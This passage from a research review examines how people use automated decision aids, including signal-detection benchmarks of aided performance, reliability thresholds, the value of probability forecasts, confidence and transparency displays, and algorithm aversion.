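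The rule also requires the two sources' errors to be independent, given the true state of the world. If the farmer's 70% came from the same radar image as the forecast, the forecast would add nothing and the answer would still be 70%.

A similar calculation gives the best possible accuracy over many cases. Someone who is right 80% of the time, and favours neither answer, has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.68, and a 93%-reliable aid has a d′ of 2.95. If the aid passes on the strength of its evidence and not just a yes or no, the best sensitivity the two can reach together is

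d′ = √(1.68² + 2.95²) = 3.40

This corresponds to an accuracy of about 95.5%. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, list the assumptions behind such calculations: the evidence follows normal distributions with equal spread, cases are independent, the person's information is uncorrelated with the aid's, and the aid's output changes neither the person's own evidence nor the consequences of an error.

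Correlated information quickly reduces the benefit. If r is the correlation between the noise in the two sources, the best combined sensitivity is

d′ = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁·d₂) / (1 − r²)]

In the example, a correlation of 0.25 lowers the best accuracy from 95.5% to 94.0%, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 93.1%, which is barely better than the aid alone. Such correlations are plausible because a blurred scan is hard for both the radiologist and the software.

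An aid that gives only a yes or no also discards information about the strength of its evidence. With such an aid, accuracy in the example is at most about 94%, even if the errors are independent. Meyer and Kuchar found that the gain from a yes-or-no aid is largest when the person and the aid are about equally good. If each has a d′ of 1 (69% accuracy), together they can reach about 1.3 (74%). But if the aid has a d′ of 2 (84%), adding the same person raises it only to about 2.06 (85%).

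### The contingent criterion model

People can't do these sums in their heads, but they can approximate the best use of a yes-or-no aid by changing how much evidence they demand. Robinson and Sorkin described this strategy in 1985 as the contingent criterion model. For example, a person might judge whether an image contains more orange or more blue dots. Each image leaves an impression on a scale from very blue to very orange, and without an aid the person answers "orange" whenever the impression is on the orange side of the midpoint. With an aid, the person should accept weaker evidence for orange when the aid's output is "orange" and demand stronger evidence for orange when it is "blue".

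The size of the ideal shift depends on the aid's reliability and the person's sensitivity. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a later experiment, shows how to calculate it. When both errors are equally costly, the ideal criterion is the natural logarithm of the odds against a signal given the aid's output, divided by the person's d′. If the person is 80% accurate and the aid is 93% accurate, the criterion is 2.59/1.68, or 1.54 standard deviations from the midpoint.

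A person who shifts this far overrides fewer than 1% of the aid's correct answers and corrects about 24% of its errors. The aid is right in 93 cases out of 100, so the person loses about 0.8 correct answers through overrides and gains about 1.7 through corrections, for a final accuracy of 93.9%. A person who shifts only half as far corrects about 53% of the aid's errors but also overrides about 5% of its correct answers. Accuracy drops to 91.7%, which is worse than accepting the aid's answer every time. Because the aid gives about 13 correct answers for every wrong one, even this low rate of mistaken overrides outweighs the corrections.

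### Seven benchmarks for one task

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people's performance with seven models of how a person might use an aid. In three experiments, 113 people at Flinders University in Australia imagined they were geologists sorting a fictional mineral into blue and orange strains. In each image, one colour had a 52% chance of filling each pixel. After practice, participants judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The researchers had told them the aid was right 93% of the time.

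The table describes six of the models. Its third column applies each model to a person with 80% accuracy and an aid with 93%. The last column shows how far each model's prediction of the participants' sensitivity was above or below their actual sensitivity, over all three experiments.

| Model | How the person uses the aid | Accuracy in the example | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
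| Optimal weighting | Averages both sources' evidence, giving more weight to the better source | 95.5% | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages both sources' evidence with equal weights | 94.9% | +0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Shifts the criterion by the ideal amount after each yes or no | 93.9% | +0.69 |
| Best decides | Always follows whichever source is better | 93.0% | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid on a random 93% of cases | 92.1% | +0.11 |
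| Coin flip | Settles each disagreement at random | 86.5% | −0.27 |

In the seventh model, the team answers "blue" only if the person and the aid both do. Its predicted d′ was 0.46 higher than the participants'.

Probability matching and the coin flip are both models of deference, in which a person follows the aid on a fixed share of cases and ignores it on the rest. Their accuracy is then a weighted average of the aid's accuracy and their own. If the aid is 93% accurate and the person is 80% accurate, a coin flip gives (93% + 80%)/2, or 86.5%. This deference is inefficient because the person is as likely to override the aid when guessing as when they have a clear impression.

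Participants' sensitivity was closest to the predictions of these two least efficient models, although the "best decides" model was almost as close as the coin-flip model. Their accuracy rose from about 84% alone to about 90% with the aid. They would have reached 93% by copying the aid and about 96% by combining the evidence perfectly. The third experiment awarded points for correct answers, but this made no clear difference.

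In two of the experiments, the aid also showed the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14". Participants did no better with these numbers than participants in the other experiment did without them. Given how the researchers generated the numbers, "Orange 2.14" meant a probability of about 99.8% that the image was orange, and "Orange 0.20" meant about 65%. But participants knew only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right, so the result doesn't show that people ignore stated probabilities. However, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) found that performance remained highly inefficient in several other formats too.

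People can match a model's sensitivity without using its strategy. Participants' answers generally leaned towards the aid's output less than they would have under probability matching or the coin flip. Bartlett and McCarley then fitted more flexible models, and two of them explained the data almost equally well. One was a contingent criterion model in which people shifted their criterion about half as far as they should have. By that estimate, they treated the 93%-reliable aid roughly as if it were right between 75% and 80% of the time. The other was a deference model in which each person followed the aid at their own rate. It fitted best when these rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which would mean that participants had no common tendency. Bartlett and McCarley considered this less plausible and tentatively preferred the criterion model.

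The two accounts predict different overrides: people who shift their criterion too little mostly override the aid when their own impression is strong, while people who defer at random override it just as often when they are guessing as when their impression is strong. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues compared the accounts in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (2023), using a task where participants judged from probabilistic numerical readings whether a signal was present. The researchers varied the difficulty by changing the average readings for signal and noise. A mixture of the two accounts fitted the data best, with people shifting their criterion too little on some trials and deferring to the aid on others.

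### Better aids, greater losses

Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* describes a later experiment with the same task, in which the aid was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved performance. But people came close to the best performance possible with the 60% aid and fell far short of the best possible with the other two.

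Much of this pattern would appear even if people treated every aid the same way, so high efficiency with a poor aid doesn't show that people use it skillfully. For a person with 80% accuracy, ideal use of a 60%-reliable aid would raise accuracy to only 80.7%, so ignoring the aid loses less than one percentage point. Ignoring a 96%-reliable aid would leave that person about 16 points below ideal use. Bartlett similarly notes in the thesis that the worse an aid is, the closer the best strategy comes to ignoring it.

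Task difficulty has a similar effect, since people who do badly alone have more to gain from the aid. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues tested 127 people with different combinations of task difficulty and aid reliability. Performance was below the ideal throughout, but it fell furthest short with the most reliable aid and on the hardest task. They concluded that people do not increase their dependence on an aid enough when it is better or when they need it more. People may therefore rely more on a better aid and still waste more of what it offers.

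Tasks that look more like real work have produced similar results. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants searched X-ray images of luggage for a knife, with a 93%-reliable aid. Three experiments varied when the aid's judgment appeared, how sure participants could be of what the knife would look like, and how often there was a knife. In all three, performance was closest to the coin-flip model, and so worse than with the coloured dots. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed five experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Performance was again closest to the least efficient models.

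A further face-matching experiment may partly explain why people don't follow a good aid more often. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, told 160 people that a facial recognition system was right 95% of the time. Participants judged 82.2% of pairs correctly on their own and 91.3% with the system. Before using it, 127 of the 160 predicted that they would score below 95% with its help, although they could have scored 95% by copying every answer. Only 12 expected to do better than the system.

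On average, these participants underrated their own accuracy. After working alone, they estimated it at 64%, 18 points too low, and the system's at 88%. Given these estimates, they should have followed the system on nearly every pair. They may not have done so because someone who rates their overall ability low can still feel sure about a particular pair of faces. People who trusted the system more relative to their confidence in themselves gained more from its help, much as the same comparison predicted the use of automatic control in the pasteurisation plant. Even those who said they trusted the system did worse on average than the system alone.

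People may also find it harder to combine evidence with a machine than with another person. McCarley reports in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* that teams of a person and an aid were much less efficient than pairs of people. If so, the difficulty of weighing two sources can't fully explain why people use aids inefficiently, since pairs of people face it too.

### When efficiency means speed

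*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* measured efficiency by response times instead. Students decided whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse, with help from an aid that was right 82% or 50% of the time. Each aid had its own cartoon figure. The researchers compared the distributions of response times with and without help, using a measure that equals 1 if the aid does not change how quickly students process the shape.

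When the aid was right, efficiency was about the same as without it. When it was wrong, efficiency fell on easy shapes in the first experiment and on all shapes in the second, which mixed unaided trials and trials with each of the two aids in random order. The better aid did improve accuracy on difficult shapes in the second experiment, so an aid can help people answer correctly without helping them answer faster.

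The first experiment is weak evidence that people underuse aids. The researchers excluded four of the 36 participants for being right less than half the time on difficult shapes when the better aid was wrong, which they took as a sign that these participants were not engaged in the task. But anyone who usually followed the aid would also have had low accuracy on those trials, so the exclusion may have removed some of the people who relied on it most.

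### Aids that are worse than none

An ideal user loses nothing by having an aid except the time it takes to consult, because they can ignore it if it is useless. Real users, however, can do worse with an aid than without one. Wickens and Dixon, in a 2007 synthesis of earlier experiments, estimated that this happens when the aid is less than roughly 70% reliable. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at around 75% and noted that people may keep depending on an aid below it even when they would do better to ignore it.

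In Meyer and Kuchar's analysis, users who give too much weight to an aid much less accurate than they are do worse than they would alone. If the aid is much more accurate, giving it too little weight makes the pair do worse than the aid alone. When the two are about equally accurate, errors in weighting do little damage. People can make both mistakes if they adjust too little to an aid's quality. This would explain why participants in Meyer's production task kept responding to warnings that carried no information.

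The estimate of 70% is much less precise than it sounds. Wickens and Dixon based it on an informal meta-analysis of 16 studies. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the analysis more rigorously with 12 studies and put the point at which an aid begins to help at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. When an aid chooses between two equally likely answers, 50% is chance, so it remains possible that any such aid helps if it performs better than chance. Hit rates, false-alarm rates and the share of alerts that are valid were not reliably related to an aid's benefit.

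Rein and colleagues wanted a standard for the Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. Its reliability was above 65% if they credited it for every pair of aircraft it correctly did not flag, but below 39% if they left those pairs out. Most pairs of aircraft are never close to a conflict, so counting them adds a huge number of easy successes.

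The threshold also doesn't account for the user's skill. A 70%-reliable aid could greatly help someone who is right 55% of the time but would barely help someone who is right 95% of the time. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013) reanalyzed a mammography study that had detected no significant average effect of computer-aided detection. The new analysis indicated that the software helped readers who were worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue and hindered those who were better at it.

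### Why forecasts have no such threshold

The reliability of a probability forecast depends on where someone sets the cut-off, so comparing that reliability with 70% is a poor way to judge the forecast's value. Suppose a fruit grower loses $100 whenever frost hits unprotected trees, and frost comes on 10% of nights. A well-calibrated forecast gives a 40% chance of frost on one night in five and a 2.5% chance on the others. Protecting the trees costs $20 a night, so it is worth doing whenever the chance of frost exceeds 20%.

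Without the forecast, the grower does best by never protecting the trees, and loses an average of $10 a night to frost. With it, the grower protects them only on nights with a 40% chance of frost. Averaged over all nights, this costs $4 for protection and $2 for frost damage on the unprotected nights, so the forecast saves $4 a night. The forecast is right on 86% of nights if the cut-off for predicting frost is between the two probabilities. Raising the cut-off to 50% makes it right on 90% of nights, but it then always predicts "no frost" and saves the grower nothing.

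The same forecast can be worthless to a neighbour. If protection costs the neighbour $50, neither a 40% risk nor a 2.5% risk justifies it. If it costs $1, both do, and the neighbour should protect the trees every night, with or without the forecast. The forecast would also be useless to a grower who could already tell the 40% nights from the others by looking at the sky.

A minimum standard for a forecast therefore has to specify the events, what the user could lose and what the user already knows. The idea behind the 70% threshold may still apply, since a badly calibrated forecast can do harm if people give it too much weight. But the harm would begin at a different point for each use.

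### Does the underuse of good aids transfer?

The most direct evidence comes from an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). Participants classified statements as true or false and could earn money for accuracy. An AI system gave them a well-calibrated probability that each statement was true. When this probability was close to 0% or 100%, participants were right significantly less often than if they had followed it. They still did better with the probabilities than without them, so they too underused the aid rather than rejecting it outright.

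Agarwal and colleagues then examined the cause of underuse. A person can underuse an aid by treating its evidence as weaker than it is or their own as stronger than it is. In the example of the 93%-reliable aid, someone whose own evidence justifies being 60% sure of a target should drop to 10% after the output "no target". If they feel 80% sure beforehand, they will end up at 23%. If they correctly start at 60% but treat the aid as 75% reliable, they will end up at 33%. In the fact-checking experiment, almost all of the underuse came from participants' overconfidence in their own evidence, and they responded to the AI's probabilities about as strongly as they should have. Earlier work by Agarwal and others had instead attributed underuse to too little confidence in the AI.

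The remedy for underuse depends on its cause. Publishing an aid's track record can help people who underrate the aid, but it does little for people who overrate themselves. That may be one reason participants in the dot and face experiments underused aids even though the researchers had told them how accurate the aids were. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and leave the others to people. Showing people the AI's probabilities for those other cases added almost nothing.

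The tendency to underuse good aids is therefore likely to transfer to probabilistic aids. Studies have found it with yes-or-no answers, graded evidence and calibrated probabilities, and in judgments about dots, luggage, faces and statements. It doesn't seem to depend on prompt feedback, since the face-matching participants got none on the pairs they judged. All of these tasks had known correct answers, but researchers used them mainly to measure the losses from underuse. People who overrate their own judgment would presumably do so even when the outcome isn't yet settled, as with tomorrow's weather.

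The finding has limits because participants in these experiments had the evidence in front of them and usually nothing else to do. By contrast, the students in Skitka's flight simulation had to look away from other tasks to check a gauge, and they followed most of the aid's wrong directives. Underuse is therefore more likely when users have already formed their own judgment, as a doctor does after examining a patient. People reading a forecast for a city they have never visited have little evidence of their own to overrate, so they are less likely to underuse the forecast.

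Underuse is also harder to show for a forecast than for a laboratory aid. The experimenters knew their aids were right 93% or 95% of the time, and they usually knew how independent the aids' errors were of the participants' own. Outside the laboratory, a doctor who gives a risk score less weight than its stated probability implies may be overconfident. But the doctor may also be right to discount the score if it is poorly calibrated for that hospital's patients or rests on test results the doctor has already considered.

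## Whether showing uncertainty improves reliance

An aid that gives only its answer doesn't show how uncertain that answer is, and a user who gives every answer the same weight will rely on some too much or others too little. Some experiments have found that showing the uncertainty helps, while others have found that it makes no difference. One reason the results differ is that designers can show users three different things, each of which helps with a different problem.

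### Three kinds of disclosure

Overall reliability, such as "right in 90% of cases", helps people decide whether to consult the aid and how much weight to give it on average, but not which answers to doubt. Case confidence, an estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be right, lets people accept some answers quickly and check others. An outcome probability, such as a 30% chance of frost, describes the event rather than the aid, and lets people take into account the consequences they would face.

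For a yes-or-no question, case confidence and outcome probability give the same information, since 70% confidence in "no frost" means a 30% chance of frost. They differ when the aid recommends an action. An aid might show 95% confidence that surgery is a patient's best option when surgery has only a 40% chance of success. A patient who dreads the operation more than most people needs to know the chance of success, and can't work it out from the aid's confidence.

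An aid's overall reliability also overstates how often it is right when it disagrees with the user. Suppose the aid is right 90% of the time and the user 80%, with independent errors and two possible answers. They disagree in 26% of cases, and the aid is right in only 69% of those. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, told 27 students solving visual puzzles that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their figures imply that in the 206 cases where a student's first answer differed from the AI's, the AI was right about 52% of the time. The experiment also favoured hard puzzles, which probably widened the gap.

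### Reliability information for soldiers

Combat identification aids fall between alarms and forecasts. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a report on a Canadian defence research project, describes an aid in which a device on the soldier's gun sends a laser query and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target may be an enemy, a neutral person or a friend without a working transponder, so the soldier learns only that the target is "unknown".

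The chance that an "unknown" target is an enemy depends on how common enemies are and how often friends' transponders fail. If half the people a soldier meets are enemies, the rest are friends, and 20% of the friends' transponders fail, 83% of "unknown" targets are enemies. If half the transponders fail instead, the share is 67%. If 20% fail but only one person in ten is an enemy, it is 36%. A soldier who considers shooting a friend four times as bad as letting an enemy go should fire only if the chance of an enemy exceeds 80%. On the aid's evidence alone, "unknown" would justify firing only where enemies are common and transponder failures are rare.

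Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) measured reliance by comparing how ready participants were to fire with how ready an ideal participant would be, given the share of enemies and the payoffs for each outcome. This measures a person's policy over many decisions rather than the result of any single one, so it would work equally well for reliance on a forecast.

Bryant reports that participants found it hard to estimate the aid's reliability, but telling them the true figure led to appropriate trust and reliance. In another experiment, changing how participants activated the aid and how it displayed its answer affected their trust but generally not their reliance. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared ways of displaying reliability. A symbol that faded as reliability fell made participants better at telling friends from enemies. Showing the aid's reliability and its identification in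 one display led to more appropriate reliance than showing them separately.

These results are encouraging for probabilistic aids, because participants had to act on a message that made an enemy more likely but not certain. But the experimenters could state the reliability exactly because they had set it themselves. In combat, nobody may know how many transponders have failed or how many of the people nearby are enemies.

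### Experiments in which it helped

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) in which pilots made decisions about in-flight icing with the help of an aid. Pilots who saw a graph of the aid's confidence in each case were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. The advice was right in 89% of the high-confidence cases and 25% of the low-confidence ones. Many pilots rejected all low-confidence advice. This made them wrong whenever that advice was right, but it was still a good rule without other evidence.

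Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) studied likelihood alarms, which have at least one level between "all clear" and a full alarm. For example, a three-level alarm might show "OK", "potentially too high" or "too high". Tatasciore and colleagues report that people performed better with likelihood alarms than with ordinary ones, presumably because they could judge more accurately how likely a critical event was.

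Showing people outcome probabilities has improved their weather-related decisions. In LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment, seeing the chance of freezing helped even the group whose advice already used the best threshold. An ideal user in that group would have gained nothing from the probability, because the advised action already had the lower expected cost. The students probably did better because seeing the probability led them to follow good advice more often.

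Parmar and Thomas (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, cite Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) among several studies in which numerical uncertainty helped people understand forecasts and make better decisions. Parmar and Thomas's own experiment concerned cumulative risk, the chance that something happens at least once over a period. For example, a 10% risk in each of three independent periods gives a 27% risk overall (1 − 0.9³). People tend to underestimate cumulative risk. They also could not use this calculation for a flight near storms, because the storm cells move together and the risks are not independent.

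The analysis covered 324 students, who looked at radar images and judged whether a route would stay at least 20 nautical miles from hazardous weather for the next 45 minutes. One group had only the radar. Three others also saw the probability that the route would come too close, from tools with Brier scores of 0.17 (which matched current forecasting ability), 0.09 and 0.04. With radar alone, students' confidence ratings scored about 0.25, which is what someone would get by answering 50% every time. Students with the most accurate tool did 41% better, scoring about 0.15, but those with the tool of current accuracy did only 7% better, scoring about 0.23. They would have scored 0.04 and 0.17 if they had repeated the displayed probabilities.

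The most accurate tool was a poor test of how people use well-calibrated probabilities. Parmar and Thomas report that it showed an average of 80% for routes that met hazardous weather and 20% for those that did not. With a Brier score of 0.04, the figures can hardly have varied from these averages, so nearly every dangerous route must have shown about 80%. Hazardous weather therefore occurred almost every time the tool showed 80%, and a student who noticed this could have treated any figure above 50% as certain danger. The experiment also compared the probability only with having no tool, so it can't show whether a simple "safe" or "unsafe" label would have worked as well.

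The standard trust questionnaire suited this tool poorly. Only 46 to 69% of students answered its distrust items, compared with 81 to 91% for its trust items. Parmar and Thomas suspect that the questionnaire suits warning systems better than tools that display a probability. If so, comparing trust ratings for the two kinds of aid may be a poor way to find out whether people trust them differently.

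### Experiments in which it made no difference

The numerical ratings in the coloured-dot experiments had not helped participants, who didn't know exactly what the numbers meant. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested clearer formats on the same kind of task with a 93%-reliable aid. These included likelihood ratios such as 39:1, confidence ratings, and words, which language models also use to express confidence. Performance was similar in every format and well below the ideal. With such a reliable aid, showing its confidence in each case can add little, because ideal use of graded evidence is only slightly more accurate than ideal use of a plain answer.

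Tatasciore and colleagues tested confidence labels on individual recommendations with a less reliable aid. In their experiment, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. An aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. For about half the students, each recommendation was also labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The students had learned that the aid was right 90% of the time when highly confident and 60% when somewhat confident, and both figures were accurate. The labels made no difference overall, as students' sensitivity to whether the advice was right was 1.98 with them and 1.99 without.

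The labels changed how readily students accepted advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad. Students accepted 91% of the correct "highly confident" recommendations and 87% of the correct "somewhat confident" ones. They rejected 64% of the wrong "highly confident" recommendations and 74% of the wrong "somewhat confident" ones. By the contingent criterion model, students leaned towards "somewhat confident" advice by 0.23 standard deviations, close to the ideal of about 0.22. They leaned towards "highly confident" advice by 0.53, less than half the ideal of about 1.22. They were right in about 88% of the "highly confident" cases, and would have been right in 90% if they had accepted every one of those recommendations.

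Even ideal use of the labels would have improved these students' accuracy only slightly. In practice rounds without the aid, they were right about 83% of the time. If their errors were independent of the aid's, an ideal user with that accuracy would reach about 86.5% with unlabelled advice and 88.1% with labelled advice. An experiment with 64 people in one group and 67 in the other could easily miss such a small difference. Also, advice with either label was more likely right than wrong, so neither label gave students a reason to reject it unless they had evidence of their own. In the icing experiment, by contrast, low confidence was a sufficient reason to reject the advice.

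Transparency, here meaning showing how the aid arrived at its recommendation, did help. Every student completed half the missions with a simple display and half with a detailed one, which showed which environmental factors the aid had considered and how they changed its scores. The detailed display raised sensitivity from 1.81 to 2.15 and shortened correct decisions by about a second. Nearly all the benefit came from accepting more correct recommendations. Students without confidence labels accepted 91% of correct recommendations with the detailed display, up from 85% with the simple one, but rejected only 73% of wrong ones, up from 72%.

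*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) found a similar asymmetry. Its 193 participants did a version of the same task with an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. Participants rejected more good advice from the less reliable aid, but greater transparency eliminated this difference. It did not reduce their acceptance of bad advice from the more reliable aid, possibly because they had stopped checking that aid closely.

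The finding about transparency may not transfer to forecasts. In the vehicle task, students could check the aid's calculation against the facts on the map. If the aid had overlooked heavy rain, for example, the rain symbol was missing from its graph. A sound weather forecast contains no such mistake even when the less likely outcome occurs, so a display of the forecaster's reasoning looks the same whichever outcome follows.

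### Whether a second task explains the difference

Participants in the alarm studies had another task to do at the same time, while those in the dot and vehicle experiments did not. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people depend more on confidence information when they have too little time to verify the advice.

For example, suppose a worker faces 20 alarms. Ten are right 90% of the time, the other ten are right 50% of the time, and checking an alarm always reveals whether it is right. If the worker has time for ten checks and can see which alarms are doubtful, checking those ten and accepting the rest gives an average of 19 correct decisions. If all the alarms look alike, ten checks give an average of only 17. With time to check everything, the worker gets all 20 right in both cases. With no time to check anything, the worker averages 14 in both cases, since rejecting a 50% alarm is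 no better than accepting it. Confidence information therefore helps this worker only when there is time for some of the checks but not all.

The vehicle experiment fits this explanation. Students had 25 seconds for each mission and needed only about 11 for a correct decision, so they had time to check every recommendation. The dot experiments fit it too, because participants had only the image to examine. But neither set of experiments varied both the second task and the confidence information, so the explanation remains untested. Researchers could test it by giving people the same aid with and without confidence labels, and with and without a second task.

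Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because probabilities also helped students who were deciding whether to salt roads and had no way to check the forecast. They helped there because one of the two possible mistakes was much worse than the other, so it made sense to salt the roads at a 25% chance of freezing but not at 15%. In the dot and vehicle tasks, participants only had to be right as often as possible, so the best choice was the same at 60% as at 90%. With forecasts and risk scores, one mistake is usually worse than the other, which is a reason to expect that showing probabilities will help more than those two tasks suggest.

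### Probabilities, explanations and warnings about limitations

Designers also have to choose between showing probabilities and showing reasons, and the better choice seems to depend on the task. In a second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 100 students solved visual puzzles with an AI that was right in six cases out of ten. Students without the AI got 24.6% right, and the four groups with it got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that saw a probability for each possible answer did best, but the differences between the four groups were not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for students who read a language model's explanation. The differences across the four groups in these cases fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

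The results were different for 80 students who answered questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. The AI was again right in six cases out of ten.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
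| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the students who received the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone, and they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

The two experiments can't show why the best support differed. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation suits a verbal problem better than a visual one. But the probabilities also came from different sources, an image model for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the logic questions. ChatGPT-5 often gave wrong answers a very high probability, which could not help anyone spot the errors. Cohen and colleagues may have made this worse by choosing a set of questions on which the AI got four in ten wrong. Even a model with good forecast calibration over all LSAT questions would look overconfident on a set chosen partly for its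 mistakes.

The puzzle probabilities were more useful for deciding whose answer to take. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if the AI's answer had been used whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and the student's answer otherwise. They calculated this after the experiment from the same students' answers, so the rule still needs to be tested on new people. The rule resembles the policy that worked best in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment.

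Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, gave 418 British adults all three kinds of disclosure at once. Participants learned the overall accuracy of an AI system for detecting skin cancer and then judged its output for 15 images. Each image came with a melanoma score and a reliability score, which measured how closely the image resembled the system's training images. Before they began, one group also learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could change the scores greatly.

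This warning had no clear effect on general trust in the system. It affected ratings of individual predictions, though inconsistently, compared with a group that had seen no examples. Ratings also didn't move closer to the system's actual performance over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which lesions were melanomas. The melanoma and reliability scores could also conflict. In one case they were 98 and 11, and the display did not show what chance of melanoma they implied together.

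Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw influenced them more than the information they received beforehand. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variance in the gap between ratings of trust and the AI's performance, while the introductory information explained about 3%. But the AI's performance differed between sets, so the gap would have varied even if everyone had given identical ratings. For the ratings themselves, the set of cases explained about 6% of the variance and the introductory information about 5%. Participants also gave only their opinions of the predictions and made no decisions.

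### Miscalibrated confidence and confident errors

Displayed confidence is only as useful as it is accurate. Suppose a doctor is 80% sure that a patient has no fracture, and software reports a fracture with 90% confidence. If the two judgments are independent and half of such patients have fractures, the chance of a fracture is 69%. But if the software is right only 70% of the time when it states 90% confidence, the chance is 37%. A doctor who trusts the stated confidence will then treat a fracture that probably isn't there. Developers can use the outcomes of past cases to correct the stated confidence, but the correction may not hold for patients unlike those in the past cases.

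An aid can report its confidence accurately and still make errors with high confidence. In the vehicle experiment of Tatasciore and colleagues, the aid made 25 errors in every 100 missions. Twenty of them were labelled "somewhat confident", which gave students some warning, but so were 30 correct recommendations. The other five errors were labelled "highly confident", as were 45 correct recommendations. Students could detect those five errors only by checking the advice against the map, and the "highly confident" label gave them less reason to check.

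## Why people reject good algorithms when outcomes are uncertain

People sometimes prefer human judgment to an algorithm that performs better, even when they know how well each performs. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. The best-known experiments on it used forecasts, not alarms. One explanation is that people reject algorithms because the outcome itself is unpredictable. If this is right, people will reject good forecasting aids for a reason that hardly applies to machines that can be right almost every time.

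### Choosing a forecaster after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people. In three of them, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They read about real past applicants, including their test scores and work experience, and forecast each one's eventual percentile among classmates. In the other two, participants forecast where each American state ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data.

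Four of the experiments randomly divided participants into four groups. Before the main task, one group saw how well their own forecasts did over 10 or 15 practice cases, one saw how well the model's did, one saw both, and one skipped the practice. Everyone then chose once whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. The human was the participant in most of the experiments and an earlier participant in one. In the fifth experiment, everyone saw how well both forecasters did.

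The model's forecasts were clearly more accurate than people's. In the first admissions experiment, its practice forecasts missed by an average of 23 percentiles, and the participants' missed by 27. In the airline experiments, the model missed by an average of about four ranks and people by about eight. Of the 741 people who saw both forecasters, 83% saw the model do better.

People who had seen both the model and the human make forecasts were nevertheless less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. The reported test statistics imply a gap of roughly 40 percentage points in the first admissions experiment, 24 in the one where the human forecaster was someone else, and 13 to 15 in the airline experiments. In three of these four experiments, the gap was still statistically significant among people who had seen the model outperform the human. Overall, most people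 who had seen the model perform chose to bet on the human. In the first experiment, they would have earned an average of $1.78 from the model's forecasts and $1.38 from their own.

Participants noticed that both they and the model made mistakes. In the larger airline experiment, people without practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly and themselves to rank 17. People who had seen both make forecasts expected about half as many, 16 and 9. The true figures were 6 and 2. But the group that had seen both had less confidence in the model, averaging 3.36 on a five-point scale compared with 3.75 in the group without practice, while self-confidence was almost the same, at 2.90 and 2.92.

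These experiments tested the effect of seeing errors, not of uncertainty. The gap was larger for forecasts of students' success than for forecasts of airline passenger numbers, which are easier to predict. The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the outcomes in the first task and 0.92 in the second. The larger gap in the harder task fits the idea that unpredictability increases aversion, but the tasks also differed in their participants and payment rules.

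### Why a chance of perfection might matter more than average error

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, argue that unpredictability does matter. Their argument has four steps:

1. People feel each further unit of error less than the one before. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by two seems larger than the difference between being off by 10 and being off by 12.
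2. They therefore favour methods that have some chance of a near-perfect answer, even if the average error is larger.
3. The less predictable an outcome is, the less often even the best possible algorithm can come close to it.
4. People therefore choose the best algorithm less often as outcomes become less predictable.

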